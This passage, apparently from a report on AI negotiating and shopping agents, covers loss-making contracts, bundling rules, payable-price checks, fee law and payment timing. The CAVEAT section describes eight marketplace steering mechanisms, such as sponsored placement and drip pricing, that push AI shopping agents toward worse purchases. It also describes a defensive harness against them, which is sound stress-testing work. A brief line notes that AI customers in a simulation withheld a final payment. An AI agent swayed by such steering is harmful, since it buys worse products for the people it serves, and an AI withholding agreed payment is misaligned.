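### Contracts that lose money

Despite the instruction never to accept a loss, some agents did. The rates below cover the 2,136 agreements in the main set.

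| Tier | Models | Agreements that lost money for one side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% |

In one case, a low-demand buyer proposed 40 units for $2,400, reasoning that this "allows for a small profit margin". That is $60 per unit, the same as the retail price, so the buyer would make no profit even if it sold all 40. On average it would sell 36.01 units and take in $2,160.63, a loss of $239.37. The seller would make a profit of $1,200 after production costs of $1,200.

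Sellers made similar mistakes. One proposed 45 units for $900 and claimed that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

The buyer overpaid in 109 of the 138 loss-making agreements, and the seller sold below cost in the other 29. Liang and Xu suggest that the buyer's check is harder. The seller only has to multiply its unit cost by the quantity, while the buyer has to average its sales over uncertain demand.

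Two models account for nearly all the losses. GPT-4o-mini made a loss on 36.2% of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B on 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They are the only two of the nine without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. They are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Size seems to matter too. In a separate comparison within the Qwen3 family, the share of loss-making deals fell from 5.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and zero for Qwen3-Max.

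Companies buying a current flagship model should therefore see few such errors, but probably some. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, 3 of the 1,440 negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

Liang and Xu recommend automated profit verification and consider it essential for the weakest models. Software would calculate each side's profit from the proposed quantity and payment, and block the contract if either was negative. They didn't test such a check. The calculation is easy to program, but its accuracy depends on the demand forecast, which the experiment supplied and a real buyer would have to produce.

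The check also needs its inputs in the right units. In four GPT-4o-mini contracts, the total payment field contained a price per unit, which Liang and Xu corrected before analysing the results. If the payment field for 40 units at $42 each contained 42, the check would report a buyer's profit of $2,119 instead of $481.

A contract can also pass the profit check and still be a poor deal. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer earned an average of $1,405 and the seller $131. No seller lost money, so a profit check would have blocked none of those deals. The split depended mostly on how patient the prompts told the agents to be, but also varied by vendor. Buyers took an average of 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A principal who wants more than a bare profit therefore has to set a minimum profit above zero.

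### Negotiating with numbers alone

Liang and Xu repeated the main set without messages, so the agents exchanged only numeric offers and acceptances or rejections. Removing messages would be an attractive safeguard if persuasive language were the main source of bad deals.

Overall, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of the possible joint profit from 95.4% to 92.8%, while the average number of rounds rose from 2.98 to 3.15. Qwen3-32B's efficiency fell the most, from 96.1% to 85.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 84.6% to 74.7%.

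The buyer's average share hardly changed, at 54.8% compared with 53.5%, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With numbers alone, GPT-4o-mini buyers took 64.1% of the joint profit instead of 39.8%, and GPT-5-mini buyers took 51.3% instead of 41.9%. Buyers using Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro lost a few points, and the other five models showed no detectable change. Liang and Xu don't report how often the numeric-only deals lost money, so this variant can't show whether removing the conversation prevents losses. It does show that removing the conversation can reduce the value of a deal, so a company should test the change with its own model first.

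### Required, optional and forced components

A bundle is an offer that combines two or more goods or services in one deal. Its components can be:

- **required**: the buyer can't use the main item without the component, such as a charging cradle for a cordless scanner;
- **optional**: the buyer can decline the component and still buy the rest;
- **forced**: the buyer could do without the component, but the seller won't sell the main item without it.

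An AI negotiator that reads only the contract can learn whether the buyer may decline a component, but not whether the buyer needs it. It could mistake a component the buyer is forced to take for one the buyer requires, especially if the seller describes it as essential.

Offer B requires the buyer to take a support plan they don't want, so the whole $900 for the first year is an extra cost, and the cost of any later years depends on the renewal terms. Adding the $900 to the $22,000 for the goods gives $22,900, or $114.50 per needed scanner. If the plan were worth $500 to the buyer, the extra cost would be only $400. The seller's claim about the plan's value doesn't belong in this calculation.

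According to Forrester's *VMware Has Evolved*, for example, VMware condensed all its products into two bundles, and a customer who uses one product must pay for the whole bundle. Forrester reports that technology managers see the new packaging as a major reason for their price increases.

A component forced on the buyer can still create joint value. Suppose the support plan costs the seller $300 to provide and the buyer pays $900 for it. If the plan is worth nothing to the buyer, the seller makes a $600 profit and the other $300 is wasted. If it is worth $500 to the buyer, it creates $200 of joint value, although the buyer still loses $400. Removing the plan would help the buyer in both cases but would reduce joint value in the second.

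### Testing a rule against forced components

In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a rule of this kind on simulated hotel bookings, then found a flaw in their own test. The buyers had private values for components such as breakfast, a quiet room and late checkout. After two rounds of questions, the seller offered a base package at one price and could add optional extras at separate prices.

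They measured the results with three formulas:

Buyer's surplus = *V*(*S*) − *p* − *o*

Seller's profit = *p* − *C*(*S*)

Welfare = *V*(*S*) − *C*(*S*) − *o*

Here *S* is the set of components the buyer accepts, *V*(*S*) is its value to the buyer, *C*(*S*) is its cost to the hotel, *p* is the price, and *o* is the value of the buyer's best alternative. All three measures are zero if there is no booking. Welfare is the sum of the other two, so the price cancels here too.

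The rule against forced components limited the base package to what the buyer needed and made everything else optional. A second rule blocked questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The table shows the average change in welfare with both rules compared with neither, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bundling rule. Zhu and Chang used three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, given in billions of parameters (B).

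| Model size | First test | Corrected test | 95% interval for the corrected test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3B | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14B | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The first test changed the offer format as well as the rules. Sellers without rules had to offer a single package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Sellers under the rules used a form that listed extras separately, and software chose the best combination for the buyer. The corrected test gave all sellers the same form and all buyers the same software.

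At 1.5B, the gain fell by 92%, so most of the original improvement probably came from the form and the software. This suggests a buyer may benefit from requesting separate prices and letting software choose among them, even without a rule for sellers. Zhu and Chang didn't test this directly.

The remaining gain at 14B is also weak evidence for the bundling rule. Each rule on its own slightly reduced welfare, one by 3.5 and the other by 8.4. With both rules, the share of negotiations that ended in a booking rose from 77% to 90%, which accounts for 77% of the welfare gain. Better choices of components can explain only a small part of the gain.

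The results also varied between runs of the same negotiation. Zhu and Chang picked the four buyers with the largest gains at 14B, which averaged +229, and ran each case three more times. The new average was +37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Repeating the largest results usually gives smaller ones, because luck helped make the originals large. But a company that ran each negotiation only once could easily have mistaken that luck for an effect of the rules.

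It is also unclear whether the simulated sellers were pursuing profit. In a small check with three buyers, Zhu and Chang told the seller more forcefully to maximise profit, and its average profit was 33.8, compared with 57.5 under the standard instruction. Three buyers are too few to show that the stronger instruction lowers profit, but the check doesn't establish that these sellers behaved like real ones.

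### When the rule creates value

Zhu and Chang replaced the language-model seller with two simple programs to see how the rules would affect sellers with known behaviour, and ran each against 60 simulated buyers. One program searched for the most profitable offer. The other deliberately forced into the base package up to two components that cost the hotel more than they were worth to the buyer.

| Scripted seller | Change in buyer's surplus | Change in seller's profit | Change in welfare |
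| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful components | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

The profit-maximising seller had no reason to include wasteful components. Without the rules, it could charge the buyer's full gain over the best alternative, *p* = *V*(*S*) − *o*, leaving the buyer with no gain. Its profit was then *V*(*S*) − *C*(*S*) − *o*, the same as welfare, so the most profitable package was also the most efficient. The two rules reduced the seller's profit by 68.5 but increased the buyers' gain by only 44.0.

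With the wasteful seller, the rules removed components that should not have been in the package. Buyers gained the same 44.0, and welfare also rose.

A marketplace operator that wants to increase the total value of trade therefore needs to know whether the $900 a seller charges for an unwanted plan is mostly profit or mostly waste. A buyer's own software doesn't need to know this, because it acts only for the buyer, who gains from avoiding the plan either way. But a buyer can't force a seller to unbundle, so a strict rule against unwanted items may also make the buyer lose a deal that would have been worth making with the plan included.

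All the language-model results come from small, compressed versions of Qwen2.5, an older model family, with the same model playing both sides. Current models may behave quite differently. The method is easier to carry over than the results. To test a bundling rule, a company should keep the offer form and the choosing software the same with and without the rule, repeat each negotiation several times, and record completed deals and both sides' gains separately.

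### Checks for quantity and bundles

Software can check the quantity and components of a deal if the principal supplies a few facts before the negotiation starts: how many units it needs, what surplus units would fetch, and which components it requires. The checks then run as follows:

1. Convert every price and quantity to the same unit, then multiply them and compare the result with the stated total. This catches a price per unit in the field for the total payment.
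2. Calculate the smallest order that the minimum and the pack size allow.
3. Subtract the number of units needed, and credit the surplus at a cautious resale price, or at zero if there is no evidence for one.
4. Compare each component with the principal's list of requirements. Decline an optional component unless it is worth at least its price to the principal. Add the full price of a forced component, and subtract only the value that the principal has put on it.
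5. Divide the result by the number of units needed and compare it with a limit.

A ceiling on quantity is an alternative to steps 3 and 5. It needs no resale estimate, and a ceiling of 210 scanners would reject Offer B immediately. But it would also reject a bargain, such as 250 scanners at $85. A company could send orders above the ceiling to a person instead of rejecting them.

The list of requirements is the part a seller is most likely to contest. A supplier might claim, for instance, that the scanners won't activate without the support plan. If that is true, the buyer should count the plan's $900 cost as part of the price of a working scanner. The buyer still has to pay the $900 if the claim is false, because the supplier won't sell the scanners without the plan. The negotiator can therefore add the charge without checking the claim, although a person may want to know whether it is true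 before looking for another supplier.

In the example order, the checks give $114.50 per needed scanner for Offer B and $104 for Offer A. A $100 limit on this figure would rule out both, so the buyer would have to bargain further, find another supplier or decide that $100 was too low for what it needs.

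## Fees and the full payable price

Offer B's figure of $114.50 per needed scanner leaves out the handling fee. The fee is $6 for each of 250 scanners, which adds $1,500.

Suppose the buyer also has a budget of $25,000 for the order. Software that compares this budget with only the goods line accepts Offer B, even though the buyer would pay more than $25,000.

| Amount compared with the $25,000 budget | Offer B | Result |
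| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods only | $24,000 | accepted |
| Goods and handling | $25,500 | rejected |

The check should use the payable price, which is everything the buyer must pay to receive the goods:

payable price = goods + compulsory fees + shipping + tax + duties − discounts

With $24,000 of goods, the budget leaves room for a handling fee of at most $4 per scanner. Relabelling part of the price as a fee no longer helps the seller. (Neither offer in the example charges for shipping or duty, and the figures leave out sales tax. The compulsory support plan would put Offer B another $900 over.)

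The payable price is narrower than the total cost. The buyer may recover $2,000 by reselling its surplus scanners, but it owes the supplier the full amount either way, so the resale doesn't belong in this check.

Sellers and regulators use similar words for different amounts. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance for British businesses, defines the base price as the price before any additions, the total price as everything the customer must pay, and the final price as the total price plus any optional extras the customer chose. A price cap usually applies to something like the base price, while the payable price is closest to the final price.

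Two quotes can be hard to compare when only one includes tax. The CMA allows sellers to give trade customers price lists without value added tax (VAT). At the UK's standard rate of 20%, a buyer quoted £96 without VAT pays £115.20, so a quote of £110 with VAT is cheaper. A company that can reclaim the VAT still needs £115.20 in cash on the payment date, but its cost after the reclaim is £96.

### Fixed, per-unit, percentage and conditional fees

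To calculate a fee, software needs to know what the fee depends on. The table uses scanners priced at $96, and all the fees are invented except the handling fee in Offer B.

| Kind of fee | Example | 200 scanners | 250 scanners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | $500 for setting up the account | $500 | $500 |
| Per-unit | $6 handling per scanner | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Percentage | 3% card surcharge on the goods | $576 | $720 |
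| Conditional | $350 if the site has no loading dock | $0 or $350 | $0 or $350 |

Per-unit fees add to the extra cost of a minimum order. The buyer needs 200 scanners but pays the $6 handling fee on 250, which comes to $7.50 for each scanner it needs.

A percentage is incomplete without the amount it applies to. A 3% surcharge comes to $720 on Offer B's goods but $765 on the goods and handling together. A 5% discount saves the buyer less if it applies only to the goods than if it applies to the whole invoice.

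For a conditional fee, the software needs a fact about the buyer, such as whether its warehouse has a loading dock. If that fact is missing, the safe choice is to include the fee. Charges for events after signature, such as late payment, are harder to price because nobody yet knows whether they will apply.

The software also has to separate compulsory fees from optional ones, and a seller's label is a poor guide. A staff guide from the US Federal Trade Commission, the FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, offers a usable test, although it was written for tickets and hotel rooms. It treats a fee as compulsory if any of these conditions holds:

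- the buyer has to pay the fee whatever it does;
- the buyer can't reasonably avoid the fee;
- the fee pays for something that the main item needs to be fit for its purpose;
- the seller adds the fee by default, so the buyer never really agreed to it.

Under this test, a card surcharge is compulsory if the seller accepts only cards and optional if the buyer can pay another way for free. A resort fee is compulsory even if the hotel waives it for guests who notice and complain. An AI negotiator may be good at getting such fees waived, but its software should still count the fee until the seller removes it from the written terms.

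The FTC guide also says that a seller shouldn't show a total reduced by a discount that only some customers can get. A buyer can be equally careful by subtracting a discount only after meeting its conditions. For example, a rebate for reaching a sales target next year doesn't reduce what the buyer has to pay today.

### Delivery terms that change the total

When goods come from abroad, two suppliers can quote the same price but leave the buyer paying very different totals. The International Chamber of Commerce publishes standard delivery terms, called Incoterms, that specify which side pays for each stage of the journey and when the risk of loss passes to the buyer.

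Suppose five foreign suppliers each offer 200 scanners at $95 apiece, or $19,000 per order. Shipping an order costs $300 for export transport and clearance, $900 for the main freight, $100 for insurance, $1,100 for import clearance and duty, and $400 for delivery to the warehouse.

| Incoterm | What the seller's price covers | Buyer adds | Payable price per scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXW (Ex Works) | goods ready at the seller's premises | $2,800 | $109.00 |
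| FCA (Free Carrier), export port | also export clearance and transport to the port | $2,500 | $107.50 |
| CIP (Carriage and Insurance Paid To), import port | also main freight and insurance | $1,500 | $102.50 |
| DAP (Delivered at Place), buyer's warehouse | everything except import clearance and duty | $1,100 | $100.50 |
| DDP (Delivered Duty Paid), buyer's warehouse | everything | $0 | $95.00 |

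A $100 cap on the quoted price accepts all five. Only the DDP quote has a payable price below $100.

The three letters aren't enough without a named place. Under FCA at the seller's own warehouse, for example, the buyer would also pay for transport to the port. FOB (Free on Board) is an Incoterm for sea freight, but American companies also use it with a different meaning for domestic truck deliveries. A buyer's software therefore needs the term, the place and the edition of the rules, such as Incoterms 2020.

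The party that pays for freight doesn't always bear the risk. Under CIP the seller pays for carriage to the destination, but the buyer bears the risk from the moment the seller hands the goods to the first carrier. If the scanners disappear on the way, the buyer has to claim on the insurance.

### Shopping agents and delayed prices

Software can calculate a payable price only if it receives the right amounts, which often come from a language model reading a web page. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents buy when a marketplace favours some products over others. They built nine simulated marketplaces, including sites for lodging, general retail, groceries and freelance services.

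In each of 52 tasks, an agent has to buy a product from a catalogue of about 70. The request has firm requirements, such as a budget, and preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference. The agent searches, compares and checks out without help.

Li and colleagues ran every task in two versions of the marketplace. Both had the same products, facts and prices, but one had eight steering mechanisms and the other, the matched control, had none. The mechanisms promoted randomly chosen products, but never the best one. They involved no false statements, and every part of the price appeared before purchase.

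Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the control and 17.3% with all eight mechanisms on. Even the strongest of the five, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Purchases of the promoted products rose from 1.3% of attempts to 62.8%, so the marketplace was steering agents toward those products and not just confusing them.

Li and colleagues switched the mechanisms on one at a time for GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort. Each row below covers 60 attempts on the general-retail site.

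| Mechanism switched on | What it does | Best product bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | puts promoted products near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | sorts favoured products first | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | shows part of the price later | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | preselects or favours add-ons and upgrades | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | adds discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
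| Friction and obstruction | adds steps to some choices | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | adds badges and displays ratings prominently | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and social proof | shows low stock or high demand | 98.3% |
| All eight | | 51.7% |

The two mechanisms that control what an agent encounters first caused the most failures, followed by drip pricing. The last three single mechanisms caused between one and three failures each, so their order means little.

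In this test, drip pricing meant that the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, and only the product page showed the price of the version the user needed. For example, the results might list a laptop at $900 when the version with enough memory costs $1,050. A rival laptop that costs $980 with enough memory would look more expensive in the results, although it would meet the request for $70 less.

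GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model from the same family, had much more trouble with this. At low effort and with only drip pricing switched on, it made 35 poor purchases in 60 attempts, all of them the drip-priced product.

Li and colleagues identified 23 attempts in which an agent found the best product but rejected it because the agent misread, forgot or misjudged a fact. Most often, the agent confused the list price with the payable price. These attempts covered 19 combinations of model, task and marketplace version, and in 13 of those combinations the same model got the task right on another try. That suggests the models could handle the price, but not reliably, which is a good reason to give the arithmetic to ordinary software.

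On the small catalogue with all eight mechanisms on, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, the high-effort version bought the best product in none of 50 attempts, compared with 90.0% in the control. Each time, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results.

A limit on the payable price would not have prevented most of these mistakes. It can stop an agent from exceeding the budget, but not from missing a better product for the same money on page 40.

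### Checking the evidence before buying

Li and colleagues then built a harness, meaning software that organises a model's work, to address these failures. It works as follows:

1. Before browsing, the model turns the user's request into a structured specification. This records the requirements, the preferences and only those priorities that the user stated, and it stays fixed until the purchase.
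2. The agent browses and marks each relevant fact as known, unknown or conflicting. A missing delivery charge doesn't count as free delivery.
3. The agent goes through all the available options under one unchanged search. As evidence, it quotes the site's total number of results or its complete list of page numbers.
4. It excludes a product only if the product fails a requirement, or if another acceptable product is at least as good on every preference and better on one.
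5. It submits the remaining products to a verification tool. Unknown or conflicting facts that matter to the request block the decision.
6. After approval, the agent reads the exact product on the page again and then buys it.

The fixed specification addresses a failure that Li and colleagues call objective drift. When a request gave two equally important preferences, GPT-5.6-Sol tended to favour whichever came first. Of the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed.

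Checking takes longer, so any improvement might come from the extra work alone. To test this, Li and colleagues also gave the agents similar advice in a prompt, without the specification or the tool. The table shows how often the agents bought the best product with all eight mechanisms on.

| Model and catalogue | Ordinary agent | Advice in the prompt | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, low effort, about 70 products | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
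| GPT-5.6-Sol, high effort, 2,112 products | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The prompt made the agents take 1.9 times as many steps as usual, and the harness made them take 2.3 times as many, so extra work explains only a small part of the gain. In the large catalogue, the verification tool alone reached 66.7% and the specification alone 6.7%. Most of the benefit there seems to come from making the agent show that it has looked far enough.

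The large-catalogue figures for the harness come from only 15 attempts. A check on a lodging site, where the rate rose from 16.7% to 50.0%, used only 12. The harness needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B reached 4.2% with it on a set of retail tasks, and 22.9% after further training on the procedure. Runtime rose to 2.6 times that of the ordinary agent.

Li and colleagues describe their main test as a stress test, not an estimate of failure rates on real sites, and they don't offer the harness as a general defence. Real purchases often have no single best answer, and a real marketplace might change its tactics once agents start using the harness. The agents also bought at posted prices, so the study doesn't show how the harness would perform in a negotiation.

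### When the total has no upper limit

Sometimes the agent reads everything correctly and still can't calculate the payable price, because the seller hasn't stated a charge. The agent can then work with a range. The low end is the sum of the known charges, and the high end adds the most that each open charge could be. For a $25,000 budget and $24,000 of goods, the possible results are:

- **Shipping between $300 and $700.** The payable price is at most $24,700, so the agent can accept without knowing the exact charge.
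- **Shipping "calculated at dispatch".** The range has no high end, so the agent should stop and ask.
- **Shipping "calculated at dispatch" plus $1,500 handling.** The known charges already exceed the budget, so the agent can reject the offer without asking.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in a benchmark that tests merchants' websites instead of agents. It rates each condition of a purchase as determinate, indeterminate (the page was readable but didn't settle the question) or unknown (the agent couldn't see the evidence). A total is determinate if the site gives an amount or a finite upper limit, and an unknown tax or fee never counts as zero.

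In one case, a resort included a compulsory charge in its nightly rate but didn't mention tax. The agent couldn't confirm that the stay fitted the budget, but it could still decline because the cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the user's requirement. An agent should therefore check the other conditions before spending time finding out a missing charge.

Missing charges were common when software with fixed rules examined 330 online merchants for a purchase of one item with delivery to New York. Using a simple web client, the software could determine the full total at 18 merchants. It found the total undetermined at 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at the other 41. It couldn't classify the remaining 134 merchants, for example because it couldn't read the page.

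Those numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is for a buyer. The software never opened a cart or checkout page, where many shops show tax and shipping before payment. It also ignored published tax rates. The test budget was 25% above the displayed price, and sales tax in New York City is just under 9%, so an agent with a tax table could have calculated the maximum tax.

The rules were sometimes wrong too. An AI model reviewed 192 of their verdicts on costs, delivery and returns and agreed with only 62%. Most of the disagreements concerned terms that the page did state. Employees of Evolutionairy AI wrote the benchmark, and the company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

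Unlike an agent reading a shop page, an AI negotiator can ask the seller for a limit. "Freight will not exceed $700" is enough to complete the calculation. A broader clause could say that the quoted total includes every charge the buyer must pay to receive the goods. If the seller refuses both, the negotiator should pass the decision to a person.

### What the law lets sellers leave out

Several laws now require sellers to show something close to the payable price from the start. They differ in which purchases they cover and which charges sellers can disclose later. The table shows the rules as of November 2026.

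| Law | Purchases covered | What the first price may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US: FTC fee rule, since May 2025 | live-event tickets and short-term lodging, for people and businesses | taxes and other government charges, shipping, optional extras |
| California: SB 478, since July 2024 | most consumer goods and services | government taxes and fees on the sale, actual shipping costs, optional extras |
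| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, pricing rules since April 2025 | consumer goods and services | optional extras and optional delivery; charges that the seller can't yet calculate, if it explains how it will calculate them |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, 2005 | consumer goods and services | optional extras; delivery charges, if the seller states them separately or warns that they may apply |

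The American federal rule requires sellers to disclose each excluded charge, and the final amount, before asking for payment. The FTC guide also distinguishes shipping from handling, and sellers must include any handling charge in the total from the start. If Offer B were for hotel rooms, the seller would have to advertise $102, not $96 plus $6.

California applies a similar principle to far more purchases. *SB 478*, a page from the California Attorney General's Office, summarises the law as requiring a listed price to include all mandatory charges except certain taxes and shipping. Restaurants and bars may list a mandatory fee separately if they display it clearly wherever they show prices. According to Advertising Law Updates' *With Monumental Price Transparency Law to Take Effect July 1*, the shipping exception covers only charges the seller will "reasonably and actually" incur, so a seller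 can't shift its profit from the listed price to the shipping charge.

British consumers get the most complete figure of the four. The total must include VAT, and if the customer can't collect the goods for free, it must also include the cheapest delivery option where the seller can calculate that cost. When part of the price depends on the customer's needs, such as the length of a rope, the seller must show the method for calculating that part as prominently as the rest of the price. Once the customer has entered the length, the seller must show the full total.

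The UK rules haven't ended drip pricing. The CMA reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors from April 2025 and found possible problems in 14 of them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CMA issues final price transparency guidance and launches first investigations* (2025). The CMA opened enforcement cases and sent advisory letters to 100 businesses. MediaWrites' *Price transparency under the microscope* reports the authority's first fine under the new regime.

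The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 that would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The existing rules on misleading actions and omissions would remain. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) reports that the proposal also addresses hidden fees and would give consumers clear rights when an AI agent buys for them. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal, so sellers don't have to comply yet.

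None of these laws would require the supplier in Offer B to include its handling fee in the $96. The US federal rule protects business buyers but doesn't cover scanners, and the other three protect consumers. So a company that buys equipment through an AI negotiator has to request the full payable price, with each charge on a separate line so that its software can check the sum.

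## Payment schedules and automatic renewals

The payable price leaves out the dates of payment. Under Offer A, the buyer pays $20,800 one month after the scanners arrive. Under Offer B, it pays $26,400 when it signs: $24,000 for the goods, $1,500 for handling and $900 for the first year of the support plan. To compare the two fairly, software has to convert every payment to its equivalent value on a single date.

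### Present value

Suppose the buyer borrows from its bank at 10% a year. If a supplier lets it wait a year to pay $100, the buyer can borrow $100 less in the meantime and save $10 in interest. So $110 due in a year costs the buyer the same as $100 today, and $100 is the present value of the $110.

A schedule can contain several payments *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, due *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on years after signature. Its present value is

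*A*₁ / *g*(*t*₁) + *A*₂ / *g*(*t*₂) + …

Here *g*(*t*) is what a $1 debt grows to in *t* years. At interest rate *r*, *g*(*t*) is 1 + *rt* for periods up to a year and (1 + *r*)ᵗ for longer ones.

Offer A's supplier delivers after 14 days and gives the buyer another 30 days to pay, so the money is due on day 44. Its present value at 10% is

$20,800 / (1 + 0.10 × 44/365) = $20,552

The delay is worth $248 to the buyer, or $1.24 per scanner. (Compounding the interest within the year would give $20,562. Either convention works if the company uses the same one for every offer.)

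Offer B's $26,400 is due at signature, so its present value is also $26,400. The table shows what the buyer would gain from two other schedules for the same amount, with delivery on day 42.

| Schedule for Offer B | Present value | Paid before delivery | Still unpaid after delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at signature | $26,400 | $26,400 | $0 |
| 30% at signature, 60% on delivery, 10% on day 72 | $26,169 | $7,920 | $2,640 |
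| Everything on day 72 | $25,889 | $0 | $26,400 |

Paying on day 72 instead of at signature would save the buyer $511, which is less than the cost of the surplus scanners or the handling fee. At an annual rate of 10%, a month's delay changes the cost of a payment by only about 0.8%, so payment dates matter most when the amounts are large, the delays are long or the buyer's cost of capital is high.

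The rate should come from the buyer's finance department, since it depends on what the buyer would otherwise do with the money. For a company with spare cash earning 4%, Offer A's payment has a present value of $20,700.

Software also has to identify which event starts the payment period. "Net 30" means that the full sum is due in 30 days, but the contract has to specify whether the 30 days run from delivery or from the invoice. If Offer A's supplier sent its invoice at signature and the 30 days ran from then, the payment would be due on day 30 and its present value would rise by $78. The buyer would also have only 16 days after delivery to test the scanners before paying.

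### Early-payment discounts

Suppliers often offer a discount for paying an invoice early. Under the trade term "2/10 net 30", the buyer can take 2% off if it pays within 10 days, and otherwise owes the full sum on day 30. For a $100 invoice, the buyer can pay $98 on day 10 or $100 on day 30.

A buyer who waits is in effect borrowing $98 for 20 days and paying $2 for it. The interest is 2/98, or 2.04%, and there are 18.25 periods of 20 days in a year:

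(2 / 98) × (365 / 20) = 37.2% a year

With compounding, the rate is 44.6%. A buyer who can borrow from a bank at 10% should therefore do so and pay on day 10. On a $20,800 invoice, the discount is $416 and the loan interest is $112, so the buyer gains $304. At that bank rate, any discount above 0.54% would be worth taking.

The 37% figure applies if the buyer would otherwise pay on day 30. If it usually pays on day 60 and the supplier never charges for the delay, waiting costs it 14.9% a year. The discount is worth nothing to a company whose accounts department takes two weeks to approve an invoice. The negotiator should count the discount only if the company can reliably pay within 10 days.

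Both sides can gain from early payment when the supplier borrows at a higher rate than the buyer. Suppose the supplier borrows at 18% and the buyer at 10%, and the buyer could pay a $20,800 invoice 11 days early for a discount. The buyer gains if the discount is more than $62, and the supplier gains if it is less than $112, so any discount in between benefits both.

PYMNTS (2026) says that buyers' and suppliers' AI agents "may eventually" bargain over payment timing in real time, making this calculation for individual invoices, though net-30 terms still dominate. Walmart's Pactum chatbot already negotiates payment terms with suppliers, so the new part would be continuously repricing the payment date after the contract has set one. PYMNTS expects that clean data, treasury policies that software can read and hard limits on the agents' authority will determine whether companies let them make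 such deals or only recommend them.

### Supplier failure and lost leverage

An early-payment discount usually applies after the goods have arrived, when a buyer who pays early gives up mainly interest. Paying before delivery has two further disadvantages.

A prepaid supplier may fail before it delivers. The expected loss is

chance of failure before delivery × (amount prepaid − amount recovered)

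Suppose the supplier in Offer B gave 2% off for payment at signature instead of on day 72. The buyer would gain $17 by paying $25,872 now instead of an amount with a present value of $25,889. But if the supplier had a 1% chance of failing before day 72 and the buyer would recover nothing, the expected loss would be $259. A buyer who considered only interest would wrongly choose to pay early.

Raising the interest rate is a poor way to account for the risk that a supplier fails before delivering prepaid goods, because interest grows steadily with time and this risk may not. A supplier in trouble may be most likely to fail next week. The risk ends once the goods are delivered, however long the buyer takes to pay any remaining balance.

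A buyer also loses leverage once it has paid. Suppose 20 of the 250 scanners arrive broken, at a cost of $1,920. A buyer who still owes for them may be able to hold back that amount until the supplier sends replacements, if the contract allows it. A buyer who has already paid must ask for a refund and perhaps go to court. The expected cost of the lost leverage is

chance of a dispute × amount in dispute × fall in the share recovered

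If this dispute has a 10% chance of happening and would cut recovery from 100% to 60%, that cost is $77. The percentages are guesses, and a real company would have to estimate them from its past disputes. The example order includes no information on either supplier's finances or record, so its figures leave out both the failure risk and the lost leverage.

Buyers can also misuse their leverage. AI customers in a simulation called ContractSim withheld a final payment, and a supplier who fears this has a legitimate reason to ask for money in advance. A small supplier may also need the money to buy parts. Splitting the payment is a natural compromise. The 30/60/10 schedule in the table would reduce the prepaid amount from $26,400 to $7,920 and let the buyer withhold the last $2,640 if the scanners didn't work.

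### The terms of an automatic renewal

The dates discussed so far are for payments the buyer has agreed to make. An automatic renewal extends the contract for another period, and charges the buyer again, unless the buyer stops it. The cost of a renewal depends on five fields, whose values for Offer B's support plan are in the last column of the table.

| Field | What it records | Offer B's support plan |
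| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial term | how long the first period lasts | one year |
| Renewal length | how long each later period lasts | one year |
| Notice window | when the buyer must give notice to stop a renewal | at least 60 days before the year ends |
| Price increase | how much more each renewal can cost | none, so $900 a year |
| Exit fee | what the buyer owes if it leaves during a period | the rest of that year's charge |

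The notice window is easy to get wrong. If the plan's first year ends on 31 December and the contract requires 60 days' notice, the buyer has to give notice by 1 November. Some contracts also reject notice that comes too early. If the window runs from 90 to 60 days before the year ends, notice counts only between 2 October and 1 November. The contract should state whether notice takes effect when the buyer sends it or when the supplier receives it.

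A low first-year price can hide the cost of renewal. A plan that costs $100 in its first year and $900 a year afterwards adds only $100 to the payable price at signature. A buyer who wants the plan for three years would pay $1,900.

### Minimum, expected and maximum cost

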